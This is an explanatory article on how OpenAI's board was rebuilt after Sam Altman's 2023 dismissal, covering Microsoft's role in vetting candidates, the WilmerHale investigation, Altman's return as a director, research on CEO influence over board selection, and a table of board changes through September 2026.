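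There is no evidence that anyone proposed a safety specialist and was refused. Microsoft suggested no one with a safety background, so its candidates were already limited before any veto. When Musk's lawyer asked about this at trial, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. He said the challenge was to make sure that the board had "the right sort of maturity" so that OpenAI would not "blow up".

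The old directors also seem to have wanted replacements who could stand up to Altman. The names they were vetting over the weekend are not known, but the New York Times connects two candidates with them, Taylor and Summers. After leaving the board, Toner wrote that the dismissal had been about the board's ability "to effectively supervise the company" (Fortune, 2023). Someone who saw the problem that way would put independence from Altman ahead of technical knowledge, which would matter less if the chief executive could keep the board from learning what it needed to know.

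So both sides saw the crisis as a governance problem, although they disagreed about whose conduct had caused it. That shared view explains the missing expertise better than vetoes do, though vetoes may still have contributed by keeping the board small. With D'Angelo staying, only two seats remained, and the parties filled them with people who could settle the dispute. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who researches AI safety, joined in August 2024, after the board had grown.

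The board's lack of women supports this explanation. Most of the people Microsoft's executives discussed were women, including Desmond-Hellmann, Burns, Sweeney and Kilgore, and nobody is known to have objected to those four. Yet the initial board was all male, and MacLellan criticised OpenAI for leaving diversity until later. Some people cared about safety expertise and about having women on the board, but nobody seems to have made either a condition of the deal.

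### Microsoft's influence and its observer seat

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no right to choose the nonprofit's directors. According to a June 2019 OpenAI memo that GeekWire found in the court filings, investors did get a say in certain "Major Decisions", such as whether to restructure, merge or dissolve the company or pay money out to partners. These decisions needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it could block one alone. GeekWire does not list the election of the nonprofit's directors among these decisions, and Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board.

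Microsoft had influence in November 2023 because it had offered to hire OpenAI's staff and because Altman wanted its approval. Chang and colleagues reported that Nadella was leading the talks between the groups. In an interview on Monday 20 November, Nadella said that Altman was working with Microsoft "irrespective" of where he was (Jones, 2023). Microsoft could therefore keep working with Altman whether or not the old board gave in, although it preferred that he return to OpenAI.

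In his court testimony, Nadella played down his role. According to GeekWire, he said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions by asking for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Lopatto reports that he said many people consult him about their boards and that he was only making suggestions. Republic World's *'Amateur City'* adds that he denied that Microsoft had pressured the board to restore Altman.

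Nadella was right about the law, since the old directors could have elected Greene the same afternoon without asking Microsoft. The result also partly supports him, because none of Microsoft's 14 candidates joined the initial board and only Desmond-Hellmann joined later. But he did not address whether and how the objections reached the board. Nadella and Scott sent them to Altman, who was negotiating his own return. If Altman then stopped supporting a candidate, the directors would have seen his refusal but might not have known that it began with Microsoft, in which case they could not have considered Microsoft's advice and rejected it.

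Microsoft's objections also involved a conflict of interest, because it had an obvious commercial reason to keep people close to Google and Amazon off OpenAI's board. The charity might have had its own reasons to avoid them, such as protecting confidential information, but it might equally have benefited from a director who understood cloud computing and did not depend on Microsoft. Nadella's explanation at trial concerned Microsoft's competitors, and nobody in the published parts of the thread seems to have asked what was best for the charity. GeekWire called the messages "something closer to a shadow veto". That description fits the exchange over Greene but overstates Microsoft's power over the final choice, since Altman proceeded with Summers despite Smith's warning.

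It is less clear whether Microsoft wanted a board seat of its own. On 22 November, Fortune (2023) cited a report by The Verge that both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats once the board grew. Nadella has said publicly that Microsoft did not want one. Microsoft accepted the non-voting observer seat. In the messages to staff announcing the arrangement, Altman wrote that Microsoft had "exactly the right priorities" throughout the crisis. An observer could not have blocked Altman's dismissal, but would probably have given Microsoft more than a few minutes' warning. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its partnership with OpenAI.

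No court has decided whether Microsoft's influence was improper. Musk claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. His lawyers presented the text thread as evidence of how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no formal role. They also confronted Nadella with a podcast remark about Microsoft's relationship to OpenAI, "we are below them, above them and around them". According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he replied that he had been talking about technology.

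On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but KTVU's *Live updates* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. She had told the jurors that clearing OpenAI would also clear Microsoft. Because the case ended on the statute of limitations, the court did not rule on the texts, Microsoft's conduct or how the directors were chosen. Musk's request that the court remove Altman from the board also failed. Musk said he would appeal.

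### Did Altman choose his own overseers?

Many people saw the outcome as a victory for Altman. Confino (2023) reported in Fortune the day after the deal that Altman had "secured a more favorable board". Much of the later evidence supports this view. Altman discussed candidates with his main investor, presented the final three to it and asked for its consent. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board. Taylor, the new chair, had the support of Altman's employees, and in his message to staff Altman thanked both Taylor and Summers for putting their lives on hold to help during the crisis.

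*OpenAI Leaks Confirm the Story* argues that the press misread the result. It describes the initial board as D'Angelo and two neutral arbiters, and finds it encouraging that the new directors were resisting pressure from Altman's camp to clear his name quickly. Press accounts of the talks support this reading. They credit the old directors with encouraging Taylor and suggesting Summers, and Altman lost his fight for a seat. Smith, Microsoft's president, also warned Altman that Summers might decide Altman's future, which he would have had no reason to do if Altman had been free to pick a friendly board.

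Both sources have weaknesses. The New York Times relied on people with knowledge of the talks, many of whom had taken part and cared how they were portrayed. D'Angelo's side might want credit for negotiating hard, and Altman's might want the new directors to seem independent. The texts are harder to dismiss because the participants wrote them during the negotiation and did not expect the public to read them. But Musk's lawyers selected the exhibits to support his case, and the thread covers only Altman's conversations with Microsoft. It shows Altman proposing a board but not his negotiations with the directors who had to agree to it.

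The evidence suggests that the two sides compromised on who would join the board. Altman wanted a seat and wanted every old director out, and he complained about the terms he accepted. The old directors gave up their majority but kept D'Angelo on the board, and they secured an investigation and two successors they had helped choose. Toner's public good wishes to the new board are weak evidence on their own, since departing directors usually offer them.

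But the compromise was still a large gain for Altman. A chief executive normally influences the choice of directors through advice and persuasion. Altman could block any candidate by refusing to return, even though he was under investigation by the board he was helping to select. The old directors could also refuse candidates, but they used that power once and then left, while Altman remained as chief executive and would be there for every later appointment.

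Platformer reported that the initial board's three directors, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, were to appoint up to six more. Choosing these colleagues was therefore their most important job. Any two of the three could fill the seats, and nothing in the bylaws prevented them from giving one to Altman.

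## The investigation and Altman's return to the board

On Friday 8 March 2024 the initial board announced Altman's return as a director and the election of three other directors, which together took the board from three members to seven. It also announced the end of the investigation into his dismissal. The directors who left in November had asked for that investigation and, less than four months before Altman's return, had reportedly obtained an assurance that he would not rejoin the board.

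### Who ran the investigation

The board assigned a special committee of two, Taylor and Summers, to oversee the investigation. D'Angelo, the third director, was probably left off because he had voted to dismiss Altman and was an obvious witness. In an 8 December 2023 update to his and Altman's messages to staff, Taylor wrote that the committee had interviewed several leading law firms. It chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. Taylor did not name the other firms.

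In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, a lawyer who advises boards explained that boards like to hire law firms for this kind of work because attorney-client privilege protects their findings. He added that such investigations generally aim to identify compliance failures and head off complaints that the board did nothing. The lawyers can meet both aims without telling the public who was right.

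In March, OpenAI described WilmerHale's task as reviewing the events surrounding Altman's dismissal and his and Brockman's removal from the board. Over three months, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and advisers to the old board. They examined the management and governance complaints that had reached the old board, as well as other issues they found themselves. WilmerHale could not compel former directors or anyone else outside the company to talk, though OpenAI said former directors cooperated.

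### What WilmerHale concluded

OpenAI published the special committee's summary of the findings. According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that:

- The old board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The cause was a loss of trust between the board and Altman. Worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast it was developing its technology, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners did not lead to the decision.
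- The directors expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
- They acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

A board can dismiss a chief executive for almost any reason, so a wide range of conduct allows dismissal without requiring it. WilmerHale placed Altman's conduct in that range, which meant the old directors were entitled to dismiss him and the new ones to keep him. The finding does not settle whether dismissing him was a good decision. OpenAI never published the standard the lawyers used to judge what conduct would have made removal mandatory.

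Some press coverage went further than the findings. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) stated that the review had found the board should not have fired Altman. WilmerHale criticised how the directors handled the firing, but the summary contains no finding that their decision was wrong. The Japan Times (2024) was more careful, reporting that the firm had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing that would have required his dismissal.

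The summary also leaves open whether Altman had misled the board, the question that started the crisis. The directors had said that he was not consistently candid with them. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors had stated their reasons accurately, so they apparently believed this, but they could have been mistaken. It is reasonable to guess that the lawyers found no lies, since lying to the board would presumably have made dismissal mandatory, but that depends on their standard for mandatory dismissal, which is unpublished.

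Both sides' accounts are consistent with a "loss of trust". Sutskever's memo to the old board blamed a loss of trust and productivity on Altman's lying, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. WilmerHale agreed with him about the procedure. Taylor spoke more generously about the directors' motives than OpenAI's written summary did. He told reporters that the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), but the summary does not include those words.

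### No written report

Ronan Farrow said in an interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that he and Andrew Marantz had confirmed that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings. He said that all that ever emerged was OpenAI's press release of about 800 words. Farrow and Marantz had interviewed more than a hundred people for a long article about Altman, which The New Yorker published in April 2026. In 2024 many journalists had assumed that WilmerHale had written a full report and that OpenAI was keeping it private. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted the report on the day of the announcement.

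Farrow said many legal experts he spoke to found this extraordinary, and that it shocked many people at OpenAI. He pointed out that WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, led to hundreds of published pages.

There are ordinary legal reasons not to put findings in writing, because a report can leak and opponents in a lawsuit can try to obtain it. Bloomberg Law had identified a written report as a key question when the investigation began. OpenAI had particular reason to be careful, since The Washington Post reported in March 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether the company had misled investors. But these reasons better explain why OpenAI would not publish a report than why its own directors should not have one, since they could have read a privileged report in confidence.

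Accounts also conflict on which directors heard the findings. OpenAI said WilmerHale had briefed the special committee several times. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides the committee's two members had received the briefing, and Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters this was a lie. Farrow thought Altman's answer was untrue but acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed. The source is anonymous, and Farrow was describing his own article, but he also said some directors were complaining that the briefing should have happened.

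If the source is right, the directors who joined in March 2024 began supervising Altman without knowing why the lawyers had reached their conclusions. With no document to consult, they would have had to ask Taylor or Summers. Summers resigned in November 2025, after Congress released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Bloomberg Government, *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties*, 2025).

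### Scope and confidentiality

Shortly before the results came out, Gwern wrote in *An OA update* that the investigation was probably too narrow from the start to provide grounds for removing Altman. He had heard that it covered only the dismissal and that the investigators were not offering confidentiality. OpenAI partly contradicted him on scope, saying that WilmerHale followed up issues beyond those the old board had raised. It did not list those issues, so outsiders cannot tell how much wider the investigation was.

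A person whom WilmerHale interviewed told The Washington Post that the firm had not offered a way to share information confidentially. This is normal in a company investigation, because the lawyers' client is the company, which decides what to do with the information employees provide. But Altman, the subject of this investigation, was already running OpenAI again, so an employee with a complaint about him had to consider whether he would hear of it.

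Before the 2026 trial, Musk asked the judge to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury. According to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), he argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting his side's ability to examine the investigation's scope and independence. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California largely agreed to the request. She allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because testing that claim would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She also saw no basis for admitting the press release.

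The order deals with what OpenAI could fairly tell a jury and does not criticise WilmerHale's work. The judge treated the October 2025 decisions of two state attorneys general in much the same way. Jurors therefore heard about the dismissal from the people involved, most of them under oath, without hearing a law firm's conclusions about it.

### The exchange in The Economist

The former directors and their successors had already argued publicly in May 2024. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's approach to governing itself, but now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They stood by their decision to dismiss Altman. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*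 (2024) reports that they counted his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff among the signs that OpenAI's experiment was going badly.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, and the LessWrong post *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* reproduces the main passages of their reply. They rejected the claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first step had been to commission an external review. They regretted that Toner kept returning to issues that, in their view, the review had examined thoroughly, but they agreed that AI needs effective regulation.

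Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called the core of Taylor and Summers's reply misdirection. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he argued that they had rebutted a claim the old board never made, that an immediate safety concern led to the dismissal. Marcus is right about the board's November statement, which gave candour as its concern, and WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the cause is consistent with that statement. But Toner and McCauley had defended the dismissal as part of their duty to protect OpenAI's public-interest mission, so it was natural for Taylor and Summers to answer them on safety.

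Taylor and Summers's reply would have been stronger if WilmerHale's published findings had addressed Altman's honesty. The two had heard the briefings and may have had good grounds for confidence in him, but their readers had only the summary. Neither the exchange nor even a flawless investigation of one dismissal could settle Toner and McCauley's larger claim that a company under commercial pressure cannot be trusted to govern itself.

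### The circularity objection

Farrow described Taylor and Summers as two directors whom Altman "helped install" to oversee the investigation. Behind that description is an argument with three premises:

1. Altman's consent shaped the choice of Taylor and Summers as directors.
2. Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation into Altman's dismissal.
3. The result of the investigation opened the way to Altman's seat on the board.

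If all three are true, Altman owes his seat partly to the judgment of people he helped choose, and the investigation is not an independent reason to trust him with it.

Altman had a well-documented part in choosing Taylor and Summers. He discussed names with Microsoft and could have refused to come back. But the old directors could also refuse candidates, and they had wanted people who would stand up to Altman. Even Gwern, who expected the investigation to exonerate Altman, called Taylor and Summers neutral arbitrators. When both sides in a dispute agree on an arbitrator, that is normally a reason to trust the result.

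The comparison with arbitration no longer holds after the choice. In an arbitration, both sides can follow the case and challenge the evidence until the decision. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left the board before the investigation began, and took part in it only as witnesses, if at all. Altman was running OpenAI, and Taylor and Summers had to work with him throughout. Finding against him would also have reopened a crisis that had nearly destroyed the company, and that would have been a strong deterrent even for directors who owed him nothing.

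The need for broad consent is a good defence of appointing Taylor and Summers, because directors whom Altman, the staff and Microsoft all rejected would have had little left to govern. It is a weaker defence of how they ran the investigation. Both sides could have chosen the law firm together, agreed its questions in advance, and required a written report for every future director. Altman had already accepted an investigation, and it seems unlikely that he would have given up his job over those details, though the talks were fragile and nobody can be sure.

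Taylor and Summers did not have to oversee the investigation, either. Only the board could commission it, and of the three members, they were plainly better placed to oversee it than D'Angelo. But the board could have elected more directors first and given the oversight to people who had played no part in the November settlement. Three such people joined on the day the investigation ended. Electing directors first would have caused a delay while staff and investors waited to learn whether Altman would stay.

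Taylor and Summers were in charge of the investigation. They picked the firm, received its briefings and released the summary. As Gwern noted, they were a majority of the board, so no one could have stopped them from including whatever they wanted. They are responsible for the gaps in what OpenAI published, but that does not prove they were protecting Altman. A committee intent on a whitewash would be unlikely to report that the old directors had acted within their powers and described their reasons accurately.

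WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal, and on the strength of its findings the committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. OpenAI did not report that WilmerHale or the committee had recommended a board seat for anyone. It announced that Altman would rejoin the board "as CEO", which suggests that the directors thought the seat came with the job, as it does at most large American companies. Completing the investigation removed an obstacle to electing Altman, since the board could hardly have elected him while still investigating him, but it did not give the board a reason to do so. OpenAI did not explain what had become of the reported assurance that he would stay off the board.

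The objection therefore does not show that WilmerHale's findings were wrong or that its overseers were biased. But someone who doubted Altman's honesty in November 2023 had little reason to change their mind by March 2024 unless they trusted Taylor and Summers. A detailed written report would have answered most of the objection, because readers could have judged the evidence themselves, regardless of who chose the committee.

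### The three new directors

The other directors elected in March 2024 were:

- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician and former chief executive of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, who sat on the board of the drug company Pfizer
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony and president of Sony Entertainment, who sat on the boards of three public companies
- Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and a director of Shopify, who had earlier run the Facebook app

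OpenAI said that the new directors had experience of leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation. It did not say who had proposed them, how many other candidates the board had considered or whether a search firm had helped. The only known suggestion of any of them came from Nadella, who named Desmond-Hellmann in text messages in November 2023. But she had run the Gates Foundation, which made her an obvious candidate for the board of a large charity, and someone else could easily have thought of her too. Gerut notes that Desmond-Hellmann had also been a director of Facebook, where Simo was an executive. The two may have known each other, but there is no evidence that this influenced their selection.

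All three were women, which addressed the criticism that the initial board was all male. None had a background in AI safety, although Taylor had told staff in November that the new board's experience would range "from technology to safety to policy".

It is not certain who voted for the four directors. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo were the sitting directors, so they must have elected at least the first. If they elected Altman first, he could have voted on the other three. The announcement suggests that he did not, because OpenAI named only Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo as "current board members" and listed Altman separately, with Brockman and the senior management.

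Brockman still had no board seat. Gerut reported that he and Altman would both rejoin the board, but OpenAI announced a seat only for Altman, and The Japan Times likewise mentioned only him. The mistake probably came from Taylor's statement that "Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI", which was about their jobs.

The board also adopted governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, and created a committee on mission and strategy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline addressed a problem that had troubled the old directors, who relied on Altman for much of what they knew about the company. OpenAI did not specify who would read the reports, and the hotline's usefulness would depend on that.

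### What a seat gives a chief executive

A chief executive without a seat can still attend board meetings, present plans and argue for them, but only for as long as the directors want them in the room. A director is there by right. If the rules of the 2016 bylaws still applied in March 2024, Altman's seat gave him several things that an invitation could not:

- Notice of every board meeting, so that his colleagues could not hold one without his knowledge
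- A veto over board decisions taken without a meeting, because those need every director's signature
- A director's right under Delaware law to inspect the corporation's records
- A vote on electing and removing directors, on the size of the board and on changes to the bylaws

A majority of the directors could still remove Altman from the board by written consent and then dismiss him as chief executive.

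Altman's vote also gave him little protection against motions he opposed. With everyone voting, a motion needed four votes to pass whether the board had six members without him or seven with him. If he opposed a motion, it needed four votes from the other six directors, just as it would have if he had no seat. If he supported one, it needed only three of theirs.

The seat therefore helped Altman pass motions more than it helped him block them. To elect a new director, he needed to persuade three colleagues instead of four, and each ally who joined could vote in the next election.

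## What happens when directors are chosen under a sitting chief executive

OpenAI's board elected six more directors between June 2024 and September 2026, all while Altman was both chief executive and a director. His seat gave him a vote on each of them, but a chief executive can influence who joins a board even without a vote. Directors ask the chief executive's opinion of a candidate, and candidates want to know whether they can work with the chief executive. Economists have studied for decades how this influence affects how well a board supervises the chief executive, almost always at publicly traded companies.

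### A bargain over independence

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how a board can supervise a chief executive who has a say in choosing it. They answered with a model in which the two sides bargain over vacant seats. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, set out its equations again. The model has five steps:

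1. The chief executive runs the company for a period, and the board sees the earnings.
2. The board revises its estimate of the chief executive's ability and decides whether to find a replacement.
3. If the chief executive stays, the two sides agree on pay and on who fills any vacant seats.
4. The new board decides how hard to look for further information about the chief executive.
5. If the news is bad enough, the board hires someone else.

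Ability here means the profit the company can expect under that person, on a scale where an average replacement scores zero. Each new piece of evidence turns the board's estimate into a weighted average:

new estimate = (t × old estimate + k × evidence) / (t + k)

The weight t measures how sure the board already was, and k measures how reliable the evidence is. One bad year hardly changes the board's estimate of a chief executive it knows well.

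Let a be the estimate after step 2, and let p be the probability that the board obtains further information in step 4. Obtaining it costs the directors L × c(p). The function c(p) rises more and more steeply as p grows, and L is the board's lack of independence. L is high for directors with personal or professional ties to the chief executive, who find it harder to ask unwelcome questions. If the board wants to keep the chief executive, it chooses p to maximise

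p × V + (1 − p) × a − L × c(p)

V is the company's expected value if the board gets the information. It is higher than a, because a board that learns something bad can hire someone else. The difference V − a is therefore what the information is worth, and the board keeps looking until a little more effort would cost more than it brings in:

V − a = L × c′(p)

Here c′(p) is the slope of c(p). A less independent board stops sooner because its L is higher. Any board stops sooner when its chief executive is highly rated, because one more piece of information is unlikely to change the decision and V − a is small.

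The chief executive places a value b on keeping the job, for its power and prestige. If q is the chance that further information would lead to dismissal, the chief executive can expect to receive pay plus (1 − p × q) × b, and so wants p to be low. A promise from the board to look less hard would be worthless, since the directors would have every reason to break it later. But they can fill the vacant seats with people who find monitoring more costly. As long as pay is free to adjust, the two sides settle where

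V − a − L₀ × c′(p) = q × b

L₀ is the existing directors' lack of independence. On their own, those directors would choose the p that makes the left side zero. The right side is positive, so the bargain produces a lower p by making the board less independent.

As an invented example, let c(p) be p²/2, L₀ be 0.5 and b be 0.2, and suppose further information moves the estimate of a chief executive's ability with a standard deviation of 1. For a newcomer with an estimated ability of 0, the information is worth 0.40 and the board obtains it with probability 0.80. For a proven chief executive with an estimate of 1, it is worth 0.08 and the same directors obtain it with probability 0.17. Bargaining then raises L from 0.5 to about 0.8, which reduces the probability to 0.10. This change lowers the existing directors' payoff by 0.001 and raises the chief executive's by 0.002.

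The directors give way on independence because they start from their preferred level of monitoring, where a small change makes them only slightly worse off, while an extra dollar of pay costs a full dollar. Nobody in the model lies or packs the board with friends. A chief executive who seems hard to replace has bargaining power, and directors respond partly by giving up some independence. The model therefore predicts that boards become less independent after good results and as a chief executive's tenure lengthens.

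Hermalin and Weisbach's model fits OpenAI in November 2023 only with an adjustment. In the model, a chief executive gains bargaining power by performing well, but the four directors had lowered their opinion of Altman and dismissed him. Over the following days, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, which made OpenAI worth far less under any successor. Altman became hard to replace even though the directors had learned nothing that raised their opinion of him.

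The model also assumes that the board can learn about the chief executive from earnings. A mission board has no comparable figure for whether its organisation is benefiting humanity. In the model, even independent directors monitor less when their information is less reliable, so a charity's board may supervise less closely than a company board with the same members.

Pay is another difference. Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value*, estimated a related model and found that chief executives take most of their gains from bargaining as pay. Bargaining would then weaken board independence less than the 1998 argument might suggest. But US tax law penalises excessive pay at charities, and Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. A chief executive who cannot easily negotiate higher pay has more reason to seek a friendlier board.

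### Evidence from listed companies

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, used American data from 1994 to 1996 to compare companies by whether the chief executive took part in choosing directors. They counted a chief executive as involved if he or she sat on the board's nominating committee, or if the board had no such committee. Companies with an involved chief executive appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" outsiders, who had conflicts of interest.

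Share prices also reacted significantly less well to a new independent director when the chief executive had been involved in the selection. Investors apparently expected less from these directors, even though they met the usual definition of independence. One possible reason is that they may have had less time, since Shivdasani and Yermack found in an earlier working paper that they were more likely to sit on many other boards. The price reactions don't show how the directors later behaved.

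American stock exchanges tightened their rules after 2002, which greatly reduced chief executives' formal role in nominating directors, but chief executives kept an informal role. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) uses the disclosures that listed companies must make about who recommended each new independent director. Between 2010 and 2019, search firms recommended 42 percent of these directors, sitting independent directors 29 percent, and chief executives and other executives 20 percent.

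*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) uses a simpler measure that needs only dates. It defines co-option as the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office, on the theory that such directors may feel loyal to someone who helped choose them. The data cover about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010, or nearly 19,000 company-years. Average co-option was 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

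They compared each company with itself over time and controlled for the chief executive's tenure, the proportion of independent directors and other features of the board. They also used a 2002 rule change as a natural experiment. The exchanges began to require that most directors be independent, and companies that fell short added independent directors to comply. This raised co-option at those companies whether or not the chief executive had gained any power.

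| Outcome | Change when co-option rises by one standard deviation | Result from the 2002 rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor stock returns and dismissal | About two-thirds weaker | Same direction, weaker statistically |
| Chief executive's pay | 7 percent higher, about $345,000 a year | Same direction, statistically strong |
| Link between the chief executive's wealth and the share price | 12 percent weaker, not statistically significant | No significant effect |
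| Capital spending | 3 percent higher | Same direction, not statistically significant |

Coles and colleagues found that dismissals depended less on stock returns when boards were heavily co-opted, but they did not find that such boards dismissed fewer chief executives. In their main regression, dismissals at companies with ordinary returns were more common when co-option was high. This is probably partly an artefact, because co-option builds up during a chief executive's tenure and drops to almost nothing when a successor starts. They also defined dismissal crudely, counting every chief executive who left before the age of 60.

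Coles and colleagues then separated independent directors by whether they had joined the board before or after the current chief executive took office. Those who joined after were associated with weaker supervision, much like other co-opted directors. Independent directors who were there before the chief executive, about a third of the average board, were associated with stronger supervision on all four outcomes. The overall proportion of independent directors, which regulators and companies usually cite, explained little about dismissals or pay.

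Coles and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. Core, Holthausen and Larcker (1999) examined 495 company-years from the early 1980s and found that chief executives were paid more at companies where more of the outside directors had joined under them. Pan and colleagues (2013) used a similar measure and found that as the chief executive's control of the board increased, companies invested more but the quality of their investments declined, judged by the stock market's reaction to their acquisitions.

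Tests of the bargaining model have had slightly less consistent results. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) surveys three of them. Boone and colleagues (2007) found that boards were less independent where chief executives had served longer or owned more shares. Ryan and Wiggins (2004) found that the pay of chief executives with more control over the board depended less on the share price. Baker and Gompers (2003) supported the model on most measures of bargaining power. They also found slightly more outside directors under long-serving chief executives, the opposite of what the model predicts, but that result was not statistically significant. Hermalin and Weisbach devised the model, so they were not neutral judges of it.

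### What the correlations leave open

A board and its chief executive affect each other, so a correlation between co-option and weak supervision has more than one possible explanation. Directors may supervise less because they owe their seats to the chief executive. Or the chief executive may be so good that the board sees little need to supervise and welcomes advice on new members. Hermalin and Weisbach's model includes both effects, since a high estimate of the chief executive's ability directly reduces supervision and also gives the chief executive more influence over the choice of directors.

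Adams and colleagues give an example of two companies, one with a large board and poor results, the other with a small board and good results. If the first faces harder problems and already has the best board for them, shrinking the board would make its results worse. Similarly, poor results at a company with many co-opted directors could come from the problems it faces rather than from co-option. Comparing each company with itself over time removes differences that never change, but not the effect of a crisis that alters both the board and the chief executive's position in the same month, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023.

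Studying the 2002 rule change avoids part of this problem. The effect on pay is still clear, but the effect on dismissals is borderline and the effect on investment could be chance. The rule also applied only to companies that had not already given independent directors a majority.

Closer supervision is not always better for an organisation. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Almazan and Suarez (2003) in which the chief executive can put effort into a plan that pays off later. Whenever a better opportunity comes along, a strong board can cut the chief executive's pay by threatening dismissal. Expecting this, the chief executive does not make the effort, and the company would have done better with a weaker board. An earlier survey, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003), found that board composition was related to decisions such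 as replacing the chief executive but not to company performance.

Nearly all of this evidence is about businesses. Adams and colleagues left nonprofits out of their survey and called the research on them less developed, partly because data are hard to get. A charity has no share price, so the main test in *Co-opted Boards* could not be run on one. Shareholders of listed companies are a limited check on the board, because they almost always elect the candidates it puts forward, but an unhappy investor can propose rival candidates or try to buy the company. Nobody could do either to OpenAI's nonprofit, which is a reason to expect co-option to matter more there, though not evidence that it does.

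### Who joined and left OpenAI's board

The table covers the nonprofit's board from the dismissal to September 2026. The last column counts directors who joined as part of the November 2023 settlement or later. The total includes Altman but the last column does not, because he had been a director since 2015 and the question is whether other directors are loyal to him.

| Date | Joined | Left | Joined since Altman's reinstatement |
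|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman | |
| 21 November 2023 (agreed) | Bret Taylor, Larry Summers | Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever | 2 of 3 (67 percent) |
| 8 March 2024 | Sam Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | | 5 of 7 (71 percent) |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, retired general and former head of the National Security Agency | | 6 of 8 (75 percent) |
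| August 2024 | Zico Kolter, AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University | | 7 of 9 (78 percent) |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi, infrastructure investor at BlackRock | | 8 of 10 (80 percent) |
| 2025 | | Fidji Simo, to run OpenAI's applications business | 7 of 9 (78 percent) |
| November 2025 | | Larry Summers | 6 of 8 (75 percent) |
| 21 July 2026 | David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank; Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY | | 8 of 10 (80 percent) |
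| 9 September 2026 | Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | | 9 of 11 (82 percent) |

Very little is publicly known about who proposed these directors. The names of Taylor, Summers and Desmond-Hellmann all came up in the talks of November 2023, but no one has been publicly identified as proposing Altman's return or any of the other eight appointments.

The choices suggest what the board was looking for. OpenAI presented Kolter as an expert in AI safety and put him on the board's Safety and Security Committee. Ogunlesi, as Okay.ng reported, spoke when he was appointed about investment in infrastructure, which OpenAI needed in enormous quantities. Vélez and Vince joined as the company was moving toward a possible stock market listing, according to Quartz (2026), and the OpenAI Foundation pointed to their experience of leading global institutions. A board could reach all of these choices by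 asking what the business needed next. The chief executive is usually best placed to answer that question, so Altman could have greatly influenced the list without naming anyone.

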